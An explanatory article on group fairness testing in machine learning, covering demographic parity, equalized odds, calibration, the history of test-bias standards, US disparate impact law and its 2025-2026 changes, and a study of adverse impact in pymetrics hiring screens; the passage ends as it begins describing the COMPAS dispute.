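# Group fairness in machine learning: testing for systematic differences between demographic groups

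## What a group fairness test compares

Group fairness, in machine learning, is the requirement that a chosen statistic of a system's decisions or scores be equal, or nearly equal, across demographic groups. These systems learn patterns from past cases to predict something about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay, and a bank, an employer or a court then acts on the prediction. Some predictions will be wrong, and a group fairness test looks for patterns across groups rather than individual errors. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) describes the test as averaging some property of the decisions over the members of each group, so that random mistakes cancel out and systematic differences remain.

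Characteristics that sort people into groups, such as race, sex or disability, are called protected attributes because discrimination law lists many of them. Prediction is meant to tell people apart, so treating them differently is not objectionable in itself. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* objects instead to disadvantage that keeps falling on the same people. In its example, a single employer who turned away left-handed applicants would seem arbitrary, but if left-handed people were denied jobs, credit and housing throughout a society, handedness would deserve the same concern as race and sex.

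### The parts of a test

A group fairness test requires a group label for each person and either a decision about them or a score that someone turns into a decision by setting a cutoff. It usually also requires the outcome recorded in the data, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted. The tester computes a statistic separately for each group and compares the results, with some tolerance for small differences.

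Choosing the statistic largely means choosing whom to count. In Hertweck and Heitz's scheme, a tester can compare approval rates among all applicants, among applicants with a similar credit history, or among those who repay. The tester can also compare repayment rates among approved applicants. Approval rates among all applicants require no outcome data, which is one reason they are easy to check. Group labels can be harder to define than they look, because race, sex and gender are contested categories, and a comparison of men with women cannot detect unfair treatment of non-binary people.

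### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 600 in A and 400 in B would repay. A classifier, meaning a rule that sorts applicants into "approve" and "refuse", approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but assume for now that the tester knows every outcome.

| Group A | Approved | Refused | Total |
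|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Would default | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Would default | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

All the basic rates come from these counts. "Positive" here means repayment when it describes the outcome and approval when it describes the decision.

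| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | repayers among all applicants | 600/1,000 = 60% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Selection rate | approved among all applicants | 560/1,000 = 56% | 440/1,000 = 44% |
| True positive rate | approved among repayers | 480/600 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% |
| False negative rate | refused among repayers | 120/600 = 20% | 80/400 = 20% |
| False positive rate | approved among defaulters | 80/400 = 20% | 120/600 = 20% |
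| True negative rate | refused among defaulters | 320/400 = 80% | 480/600 = 80% |

The false negative and false positive rates are the error rates. In symbols, with G for the group, Y = 1 for repayment and D = 1 for approval, the base rate is P(Y = 1 | G) and the selection rate is P(D = 1 | G). The true positive rate is P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G), and the false positive rate is P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G). One equation ties them together:

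selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The selection rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for A and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 for B. The error rates match, so the entire gap of 12 percentage points comes from the difference in base rates. A tester would find a gap by comparing selection rates but not by comparing error rates. Comparing repayment among approved applicants would also show a gap, since 86% repay in A (480 of 560) and 73% in B (320 of 440).

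In lending and criminal justice, analysts often predict the bad event, default or rearrest, and call it the positive class. False positives and false negatives then swap meanings, which the textbook chapter *Classification* describes as a frequent source of confusion.

The tolerance can also change the verdict. *Classification* describes two common forms of tolerance, a maximum difference between the two groups' selection rates and a minimum ratio between them. The loan classifier passes if the tester allows a difference of 15 points, but narrowly fails if the tester requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the figure in the US rule of thumb for hiring, because 44/56 is about 0.79. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) objects to the usual practice of comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, because small groups can show large gaps by chance, and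 argues for statistical hypothesis tests instead.

### Three readings of "does not depend on"

Every group fairness test is based on the idea that outcomes should not depend on group membership, but people who agree with this idea can interpret it quite differently.

On the most literal reading, the system does not use a label such as race or sex as an input. This is called fairness through unawareness, and an inspector can confirm it by reading the list of inputs. On a causal reading, the label makes no difference to the decision, so an applicant would have received the same answer had they belonged to the other group. On a statistical reading, the groups' results are equal on average, which is what group fairness tests check.

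The loan classifier might use only income and repayment history, and never the group label, yet still approve 56% of one group and 44% of the other. Ferrara points out that, conversely, a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel. The averages are then equal even though the model applies different logic to the two groups.

The causal reading can be more or less strict, depending on what one imagines changing. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow version, which requires the prediction to stay nearly the same when the group label is flipped and every other feature is left unchanged. A model that doesn't use the label as an input passes automatically, so for such a model this version adds nothing to unawareness. Hertweck and Heitz mention a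 more demanding question, whether the person would have received the same decision if *born* into the other group. Their address, schooling and income might then have been different as well, and it is far less clear how to find out what the decision would have been.

### Why proxies remain when the label goes

A system can still disadvantage a group after the group label is deleted from its data, because other variables can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about group membership. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a standard example. A bank trains a system on twenty years of loans. The data contain nothing about skin colour, but postcode correlates with racial origin, so a system that marks down certain postcodes marks down one racial group more than another. Lenders did this long before computers through redlining, which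 denied financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were people of colour or poor. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, class redlining as a form of "redundant encoding", where other data still contain the information in a deleted label.

Postcodes and surnames are easy to suspect as proxies for a group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) separates simple proxies like these, which are single features linked to the group, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that reveal it together. *Classification* explains how complex proxies arise. Visits to the website Pinterest had a slight correlation with being female in the United States, too slight to identify anyone's sex. But a browsing history contains many signals of that strength, and a model that combines them can classify sex much more accurately. If a model had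 been using the group label, retraining it without the label may therefore produce an almost identical model that infers the label from other features, without anyone intending or noticing it.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MS&E 125 course, simulates the effect of dropping the group label from a model's inputs. The simulation generates 5,000 people in two groups, with an underlying ability to repay and a proxy, such as a postcode, that correlates with both ability and group. A model given group, ability and proxy predicts repayment rates that differ by 10.5 percentage points between the groups, while a model given only the proxy predicts a gap of 14.7 points. The chapter attributes the wider gap to dropping the label, but the proxy-only model also lacks the ability variable. The simulation's formulas imply a gap of roughly 4 points when only the label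 is dropped. Dropping the label therefore need not widen the gap and may well shrink it, but the predictions still depend on group in either case.

Deleting the proxies too would often discard good evidence. If income predicts repayment and also differs between A and B, it is both a proxy and a legitimate criterion, and a bank that discards it will make worse decisions about everybody. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that deleting proxies is nevertheless a popular approach and that policymakers may come to expect it. *Relative notions of fairness* treats deliberate use of a proxy as the easy case, because an employer who screens out women by their first names discriminates just as surely as one who reads the box marked "sex". It is much harder to judge an employer who requires an accounting credential because the job needs it, when one group holds that credential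 more often.

Unawareness still blocks the most direct form of discrimination, and US credit law imposes it on lenders. But ignoring the group label can also cause errors. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering and whose weaker students go into finance, while the majority does the opposite. A recruiter who ignores group and looks for talent in finance will pick the minority's weaker students over its most talented ones.

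### Group fairness and individual fairness

That example comes from an argument for a rival standard, individual fairness, which holds that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues gave it a mathematical form. Each pair of applicants is assigned a distance, which is smaller the more alike they are for the purpose at hand. The classifier gives each applicant a probability of approval, and any two applicants' probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between them. This rules out abuses that equal selection rates permit. For example, a firm could interview the same share of both groups but choose carefully in one and pick unqualified people in the other, perhaps to build a case against hiring from that group again. The weak point is the distance, and Dwork and colleagues list justifying it among the most challenging parts of their framework. If two groups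 are far apart by this measure, say because their credit scores differ, individual fairness allows very unequal approval rates. Equalizing the rates may require a separate cutoff for each group, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues show that some nearly identical applicants then receive different decisions because of their group.

### From test bias to machine learning

Most of these ideas are older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, and people immediately began to question the fairness of the tests that employers and colleges used. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the decade of research that followed, much of it about race.

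In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) proposed that a test is biased for a group if its predictions for that group's members are consistently too high or too low. She compared how the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted the college performance of Black and White students at three integrated colleges. At two eastern colleges, the lines relating scores to performance did not differ significantly between the groups. At a college in the southwest they did, and the test predicted better performance for Black students than they achieved.

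Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses scores, and that a fair procedure selects from each group in proportion to the share who would succeed. Nancy Cole soon refined this idea in *Bias in Selection*, arguing that applicants who could succeed deserve the same chance of selection whatever their group.

The three standards give different results for the loan example. Under Cole's standard, the classifier is fair because 80% of repayers in each group get a loan. Thorndike's standard requires approvals for A and B to be in the same 60-to-40 ratio as repayment, so the actual ratio of 56 to 44 favors B. Under Cleary's standard, carried over to yes-or-no decisions, the predictions are biased. Across both groups, 80% of approved applicants repay and 20% of refused applicants would have repaid. These overall rates are too low for A, where the rates are 86%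 and 27%, and too high for B, where they are 73% and 14%.

Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that such conflicts follow from the standards themselves. He rewrote the competing standards as rules about how strongly a test score may correlate with group membership. If group and outcome correlate at 0.2 and score and outcome at 0.5, Cleary's standard requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score (0.2 divided by 0.5), and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A standard that Cole later identified with her own requires 0.1 (0.2 times 0.5), and a fourth, "starkly simple" standard requires zero. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome has no correlation with group. He proposed giving up the search for a neutral formula. Instead, an institution should state openly how much extra value it places on selecting members of a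 group and build that into its choices.

In *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, Flaugher (1973) explained the Cleary, Thorndike, Cole and Darlington models side by side for non-specialists, and added that an institution can use a biased test fairly or an unbiased one unfairly. Work on these definitions had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s. Hutchinson and Mitchell blame the competing definitions, because it was unclear when to prefer one over another. Cole wrote in 2001 that decades of research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

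Computer scientists took the subject up again around 2011, and research grew quickly after 2016, when journalists and a software company drew opposite conclusions about racial bias from the same data on COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. In the same year, Moritz Hardt and co-authors published a criterion called equality of opportunity. Cole had proposed the same criterion for college admissions and hiring more than forty years earlier, under almost the same name.

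## Equal selection rates

Darlington's "starkly simple" standard, no correlation between scores and group, has a close equivalent in machine learning: demographic parity, which some researchers call statistical parity or independence. For a yes-or-no decision it means equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

With more than two groups, every group's selection rate must equal the overall rate. For scores, the condition is stricter. The share of people who score at or above any given cutoff must be the same in every group, according to *Common fairness metrics*, a documentation page for the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn. A bank could then move its cutoff anywhere and still approve the same share of each group, A and B.

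Selection rates are rarely exactly equal in real data, so testers set a tolerance for either the difference between the highest and lowest rates or the ratio of the lowest to the highest, known as the impact ratio. Equal rates give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1, while the loan classifier has a difference of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.786.

The difference and the ratio can rank systems in opposite orders. If a bank approves 90% of group A and 75% of group B, the difference is 15 points and the ratio is 0.83. If it approves 3% and 2%, the difference is only one point, but the ratio is lower, at 0.67. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A bank with approval rates of 90% and 75% refuses 10% of A and 25% of B, so it refuses B's members two and a half times as often, even though its approval ratio is above 0.8.

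### Conditioning on a legitimate factor

A weaker version of the criterion compares only people who are alike in some respect that the decision-maker may properly consider. If L stands for that factor, conditional demographic parity requires

P(D = 1 | G = A, L = l) = P(D = 1 | G = B, L = l) for every value l.

Suppose 700 of the applicants in A and 500 in B have a strong credit history, and the bank approves 74% of applicants with a strong history and 14% of the rest, whatever their group. It then approves 518 + 42 = 560 people in A and 370 + 70 = 440 in B. The totals and the 12-point gap are the same as before, but conditional parity holds exactly.

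The standard real example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Overall, men were admitted at a higher rate than women. But women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments, and according to Fairlearn, only four of the 85 departments showed a bias against women.

Much then depends on the choice of L. Credit history seems reasonable for a lender to consider. If the tester conditions on postcode instead, a bank that practises redlining can pass the test, because it treats everyone within a neighbourhood alike.

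### Whether the gap could be chance

A ratio of 0.786 is much better evidence of a real difference when it comes from thousands of decisions than when it comes from a few dozen. The usual check is a two-sample z-test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect if both groups really had the same selection rate. With selection rates s_A and s_B, group sizes n_A and n_B, and the selection rate p for both groups combined,

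z = (s_A − s_B) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only about one time in 20.

In the loan example, p is 0.5. With 1,000 applicants per group, the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.002), or about 0.022, and z is about 5.4, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. With 50 applicants per group, the bank approves 28 in A and 22 in B. The ratio is still 0.786, but the denominator is now 0.1 and z is only 1.2. A gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. One more approval in B would raise the ratio to 23/28, or 0.82, and change the result under a 0.8 threshold from fail to pass. The same 12-point gap becomes significant at roughly 134 applicants per group.

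A statistically significant difference can still be small. With a million applicants per group, selection rates of 50.0% and 50.2% differ significantly, but few people would care. A z of 1.2 also doesn't show that the bank treats the groups equally, because 100 decisions are too few to tell. Testers in US employment cases therefore often look for both a low ratio of selection rates and a statistically significant difference.

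### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The 0.8 threshold comes from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company that required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect, but the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because both requirements fell more heavily on Black applicants and employees and neither was significantly related to job performance. It held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this disparate impact, and they call intentional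 discrimination disparate treatment.

In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must validate the procedure by showing with data that it predicts performance, that its content represents the work, or that it measures a characteristic important to the job.

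A low ratio therefore opens an inquiry. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the three steps that a claim has followed since Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer may answer that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
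3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Machine learning papers and software often keep only the number, calling a model fair if its ratio is above 0.8. Fairlearn objects that the threshold has no validity outside US federal employment law, and that developers who rely on it may feel legally safe when they are not. The loan classifier's ratio of 0.786 falls below the threshold, but the four-fifths rule does not apply to lending. If the bank approved two more of every 100 applicants in B, the ratio would rise to 0.82, and it is hard to see what moral difference crossing 0.8 would make.

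### The argument over disparate impact

The dispute over this area of law is partly about what a gap in selection rates is evidence of. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that any screening device, whether a written test or an algorithm that scores résumés, should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Automated screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

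A rule against intentional discrimination works best when someone intended to discriminate. A model can learn from past hiring records to mark down one group without anyone wanting that result, and the rejected applicants are no better off because its builders meant no harm. Disparate impact law gives them a claim without requiring proof of motive. It does not require equal selection rates, since an employer can keep a practice that produces a gap if the job needs it. It also protects everyone, because the Supreme Court in *Griggs* referred to discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority".

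The Office of Legal Counsel objects that nearly every job qualification affects some protected group more than another, so employers are almost always exposed to a claim based on unequal selection rates. Defending a practice is expensive. For one type of validation study, the 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation. An employer might reasonably conclude that the cheapest protection is to select each group at the same rate. The Supreme Court warned in 1989 that liability based on raw statistics would push employers towards racial quotas.

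The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than the others. Fearing a disparate impact claim, the city threw out the results and denied promotion to people who had earned it. The moral core of the objection is that individuals are owed equal treatment, and a firefighter who loses a promotion so that the totals look better has been treated according to race. The Office argues that if the government may not discriminate in this way itself, it may not pressure employers into doing so.

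*Ricci* also supports the other side to some extent, because New Haven lost. The Supreme Court held that the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting liability, so discarding the results was unlawful discrimination. The law therefore already penalised the conduct that critics say it encourages. The Office replies that the city gave in to the pressure even though it was not liable. How strong that pressure is in general depends on how hard it is to show that a requirement relates to the job. The Office bases its argument on incentives and court cases, not on data about how often employers balance their hiring by race.

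The Office would keep disparate impact only to detect hidden intent. It would presume that tests and background checks are job-related, and a practice could create liability only if it had no plausible connection to the job. The opinion takes this approach partly from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. This approach is difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that the circumstances at Duke Power created at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

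The Office holds that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, a vendor that retrains a hiring model to close a racial gap and comply with the four-fifths rule may be breaking the law.

### Changes in the law since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), on 23 April 2025. It makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", and directs agencies to give enforcement a low priority and re-examine pending cases and existing court settlements. According to the order, the doctrine undermines equal opportunity by discouraging employers from using sound tests of merit, which also keeps applicants out of the jobs that suit them best.

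The EEOC followed by announcing that it would stop investigating cases based only on disparate impact (Allen and Timko, *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*). The Federal Trade Commission also gave up such cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies base decisions on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. The EEOC then submitted a proposal to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines for White House review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

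The June opinion leaves Title VII and the court precedents unchanged, so workers can still bring their own claims unless the courts rule otherwise, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory points out in *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*.

The change goes further in lending because it alters the regulation that lenders must follow. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published amendments to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had for decades recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. It now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). Since the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, a gap like the one in the loan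 example has not violated Regulation B unless the lender intended to discriminate.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026, arguing that the statute permits disparate impact claims and that the CFPB cannot remove them. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and lenders are subject to its amendments until a court sets them aside. A later article in Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides have until 12 January 2027 to file their arguments, and predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court.

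Several states have moved in the opposite direction. New York wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to Job Bias Law* (2025), employers can defend a practice much as they can under federal law, by showing that it relates to the job and that no less discriminatory alternative would meet the business need. New Jersey acted at about the same time. Illinois followed on 31 July 2026 with a law that applies to employers from 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026). Allen and Timko add California and note that some of these states have formally adopted the 1978 guidelines. A national employer may therefore still need to calculate impact ratios, whatever the EEOC does. The executive order directs the Attorney General to determine whether federal law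 overrides state laws of this kind.

### One vendor and 1,746 positions

All of these rules assume that the tester knows which decisions to count together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that choice. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

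Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random profiles in its own database. Applicants who score above 0.5 get a "recommend" and the rest get a "do not recommend", which probably means rejection in practice, since a position attracts 2,404 applications on average.

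The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant. They first pooled all applications, as pymetrics had done in its earlier analysis, and then tested each position separately.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
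| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Every group passes easily in the pooled data, but when positions are tested separately, 136 of the 772 had adverse impact on Black applicants. Some of these would be false alarms, since hundreds of tests will produce some significant gaps by chance. The last column applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. After correction, 82 of the 772 positions (10.62%) still had adverse impact on Black applicants.

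Those 82 positions attracted a disproportionate number of Black applicants. They received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figures are 14.74% of applications and 18.53% of applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by some of the researchers, misreports the 26% for Black applicants as a share of applicants rather than applications. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group in each affected position, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have passed the screen.

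### How pooling hides a gap

Pooling can conceal a gap in more than one way. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. But a group can even be behind in every position and still look fine overall, if its members apply mostly to the positions that accept more people. In these invented figures, a vendor screens for two jobs:

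| Position | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 0.88 |
| Finance | 400 of 800 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 1.11 |

B has a lower selection rate in both jobs, and a much lower one in finance, yet a higher rate overall. This is Simpson's paradox, which also occurred in the Berkeley admissions, though there pooling produced a gap that most departments did not have. Pooling can also hide gaps without reversing them, when a few positions with large gaps are combined with hundreds that have small ones. Very few pymetrics positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so reversals probably explain little of the pooled result there.

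Bommasani and colleagues argue that the US guidelines call for testing by position, since they were meant to show whether a particular employer discriminates in a particular job. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants narrowly passed at 0.809, although 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact after correction. This matters in New York City, where Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated hiring tools. The city's official example of an impact-ratio calculation appears to merge a vendor's data from different employers, so a vendor with results like these could pass.

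Testing by position makes each sample smaller. Most applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had. This is one reason they expect their figures to be too low.

The study cannot show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of the applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted job performance, so they could not say whether a gap had a business justification or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. They also studied only one vendor, whose game-based method is unusual. The result is striking because pymetrics tried to prevent it. The company aims to remove bias from each model before use. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected had been constrained in training to avoid adverse impact. However, a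 model can meet such a constraint on its training data and still fail to meet it among later applicants.

The same data show a harm that comparing selection rates would not reveal. A vendor could equalise the rates between groups in every position and still reject the same individuals everywhere. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a "do not recommend" every time, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Part of the reason is that applicants' game results stay on file for 330 days, so different employers' models use the same results, and 42 models served more than one employer. The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There, repeated rejection was about as common as would be expected if decisions were independent. In a simulation with 939 pymetrics applicants,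 each would have been recommended by at least 52 of 495 models, so nobody was unsuitable for everything. But applicants would have needed to try 25 models to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### What equal rates leave out

Demographic parity does not depend on whether the people selected are qualified. A perfect loan classifier, which approves every repayer and refuses every defaulter, would approve 600 people in A and 400 in B, for an impact ratio of 0.67. By this criterion, it is less fair than the actual classifier, which makes 200 mistakes in each group and has a ratio of 0.786.

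Closing the gap without better information also does harm. To match A's 560 approvals, the bank would have to approve another 120 people in B. If it picked them at random from the 560 it had refused, about 17 would repay and 103 would default. The bank would lose money, and many of the defaulters would be worse off. It could instead refuse 120 more people in A, but about 103 of them would have repaid.

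Demographic parity ignores the outcome, which is an advantage when the outcome data are unreliable. Fairlearn describes two situations in which it makes sense as a measure. The data may misrepresent people, for instance because a biased organisation rated good female candidates as poor. Or the data may be accurate about a world that is itself unjust. If neither is true, the criterion may not measure anything useful. Whether an unjust world makes equal rates morally required is a separate question.

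A decision-maker can also satisfy the criterion by selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as in Dwork and colleagues' example of a firm that deliberately interviews unqualified people. In the loan example, suppose the bank wants 500 approvals in each group. In A, it chooses them from the 560 people its classifier would approve, and about 429 repay. In B, it picks 500 of the 1,000 applicants at random, and 200 repay. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But the bank's records now show a repayment rate of 86% for A and 40% for B, and a model trained on those records could learn to disfavor B.

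A tester can detect the lottery by calculating approval rates separately for repayers and defaulters. In group A the bank approves 71% of repayers and 18% of defaulters, while in group B it approves 50% of each.

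## Equal error rates and equal meaning of scores

To detect the lottery in group B, a tester needs the recorded outcome as well as the decision. The tester can then compare how the system classified people with the same outcome, or compare the outcomes of people with the same classification or score.

### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that among people with the same outcome, group membership should make no difference to the decision. They called this equalized odds, and other researchers call it separation. For a yes-or-no decision it means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

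P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 1 and y = 0

The loan classifier satisfies this exactly, with rates of 80% and 20% in both groups.

Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that keeps only the condition for y = 1, as Cole's standard did, so the bank may approve defaulters at different rates in the two groups. If the bank approved 30% of the defaulters in B instead of 20%, it would still satisfy equal opportunity but no longer equalized odds.

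Equal true positive rates protect applicants who would repay their loans, because those in group B are no more likely to be rejected than those in group A. Equal false positive rates matter most where a false positive hurts someone. In criminal justice, a false positive is usually a person who would not have committed a crime but whom the system marked as dangerous.

Hardt and his co-authors saw two advantages of equalized odds over demographic parity. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, so the criterion never penalises accuracy as such. It also shifts the burden of poor prediction to the decision-maker. A bank that knows less about applicants in B cannot refuse a larger share of those who would repay than it does in A. It must either perform worse in A as well or collect better information about B. However, the criterion doesn't guarantee a useful system, since a bank that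 refuses everybody also satisfies it.

Hardt and colleagues showed how to enforce the criterion without retraining the model, by giving each group its own cutoff and sometimes deciding at random for people near it.

### Calibration and predictive parity

A loan officer deciding on an application does not yet know whether the applicant will repay. She has only a score or a recommendation, and needs to know how far to trust it. Calibration within groups means that a score can be read as a probability in every group:

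P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Under the stricter definition of equal meaning, about 70 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, in both group A and group B. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses a looser definition, which requires people with the same score to have the same rate of positive outcomes in each group, whatever that rate is. This version also works for scores that are not probabilities, such as a scale from 1 to 10, but even a score that ranks everyone backwards can satisfy it.

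Predictive parity applies the same idea to decisions. Among approved applicants, the same share must repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The loan classifier fails this test, as it failed Cleary's standard, because 85.7% of approved applicants in A repay, compared with only 72.7% in B. When 60% of applicants in A and 40% in B would repay, equal error rates of this size make this gap unavoidable. The same arithmetic conflict affects every imperfect classifier when base rates differ.

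| Criterion | Question | Loan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Do repayers have the same chance of approval in both groups? | 80% and 80%: passes |
| Equalized odds | Do repayers have the same chance, and defaulters too? | 80% and 80%, 20% and 20%: passes |
| Predictive parity | Are approved applicants equally likely to repay? | 85.7% and 72.7%: fails |
| Calibration within groups | Does a given score mean the same chance of repayment? | Needs a score, not just a decision |

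Predictive parity and calibration primarily help the decision-maker, who can then interpret a recommendation or score the same way for everyone. They also matter to the people affected. If borrowers in A are more reliable than those in B and the bank charges everyone the same interest rate, the borrowers in A help pay for the defaults in B.

Calibration also protects people whose scores would otherwise overstate their risk. In an expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues compared men and women with the same score on COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. About 65% of men with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 55% of women. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a judge who applies one cutoff to both holds women to a stricter standard.

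### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool, sold by the company Northpointe, that scores defendants partly from their answers to a questionnaire. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, analysed the county's scores in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and for most of the analysis counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

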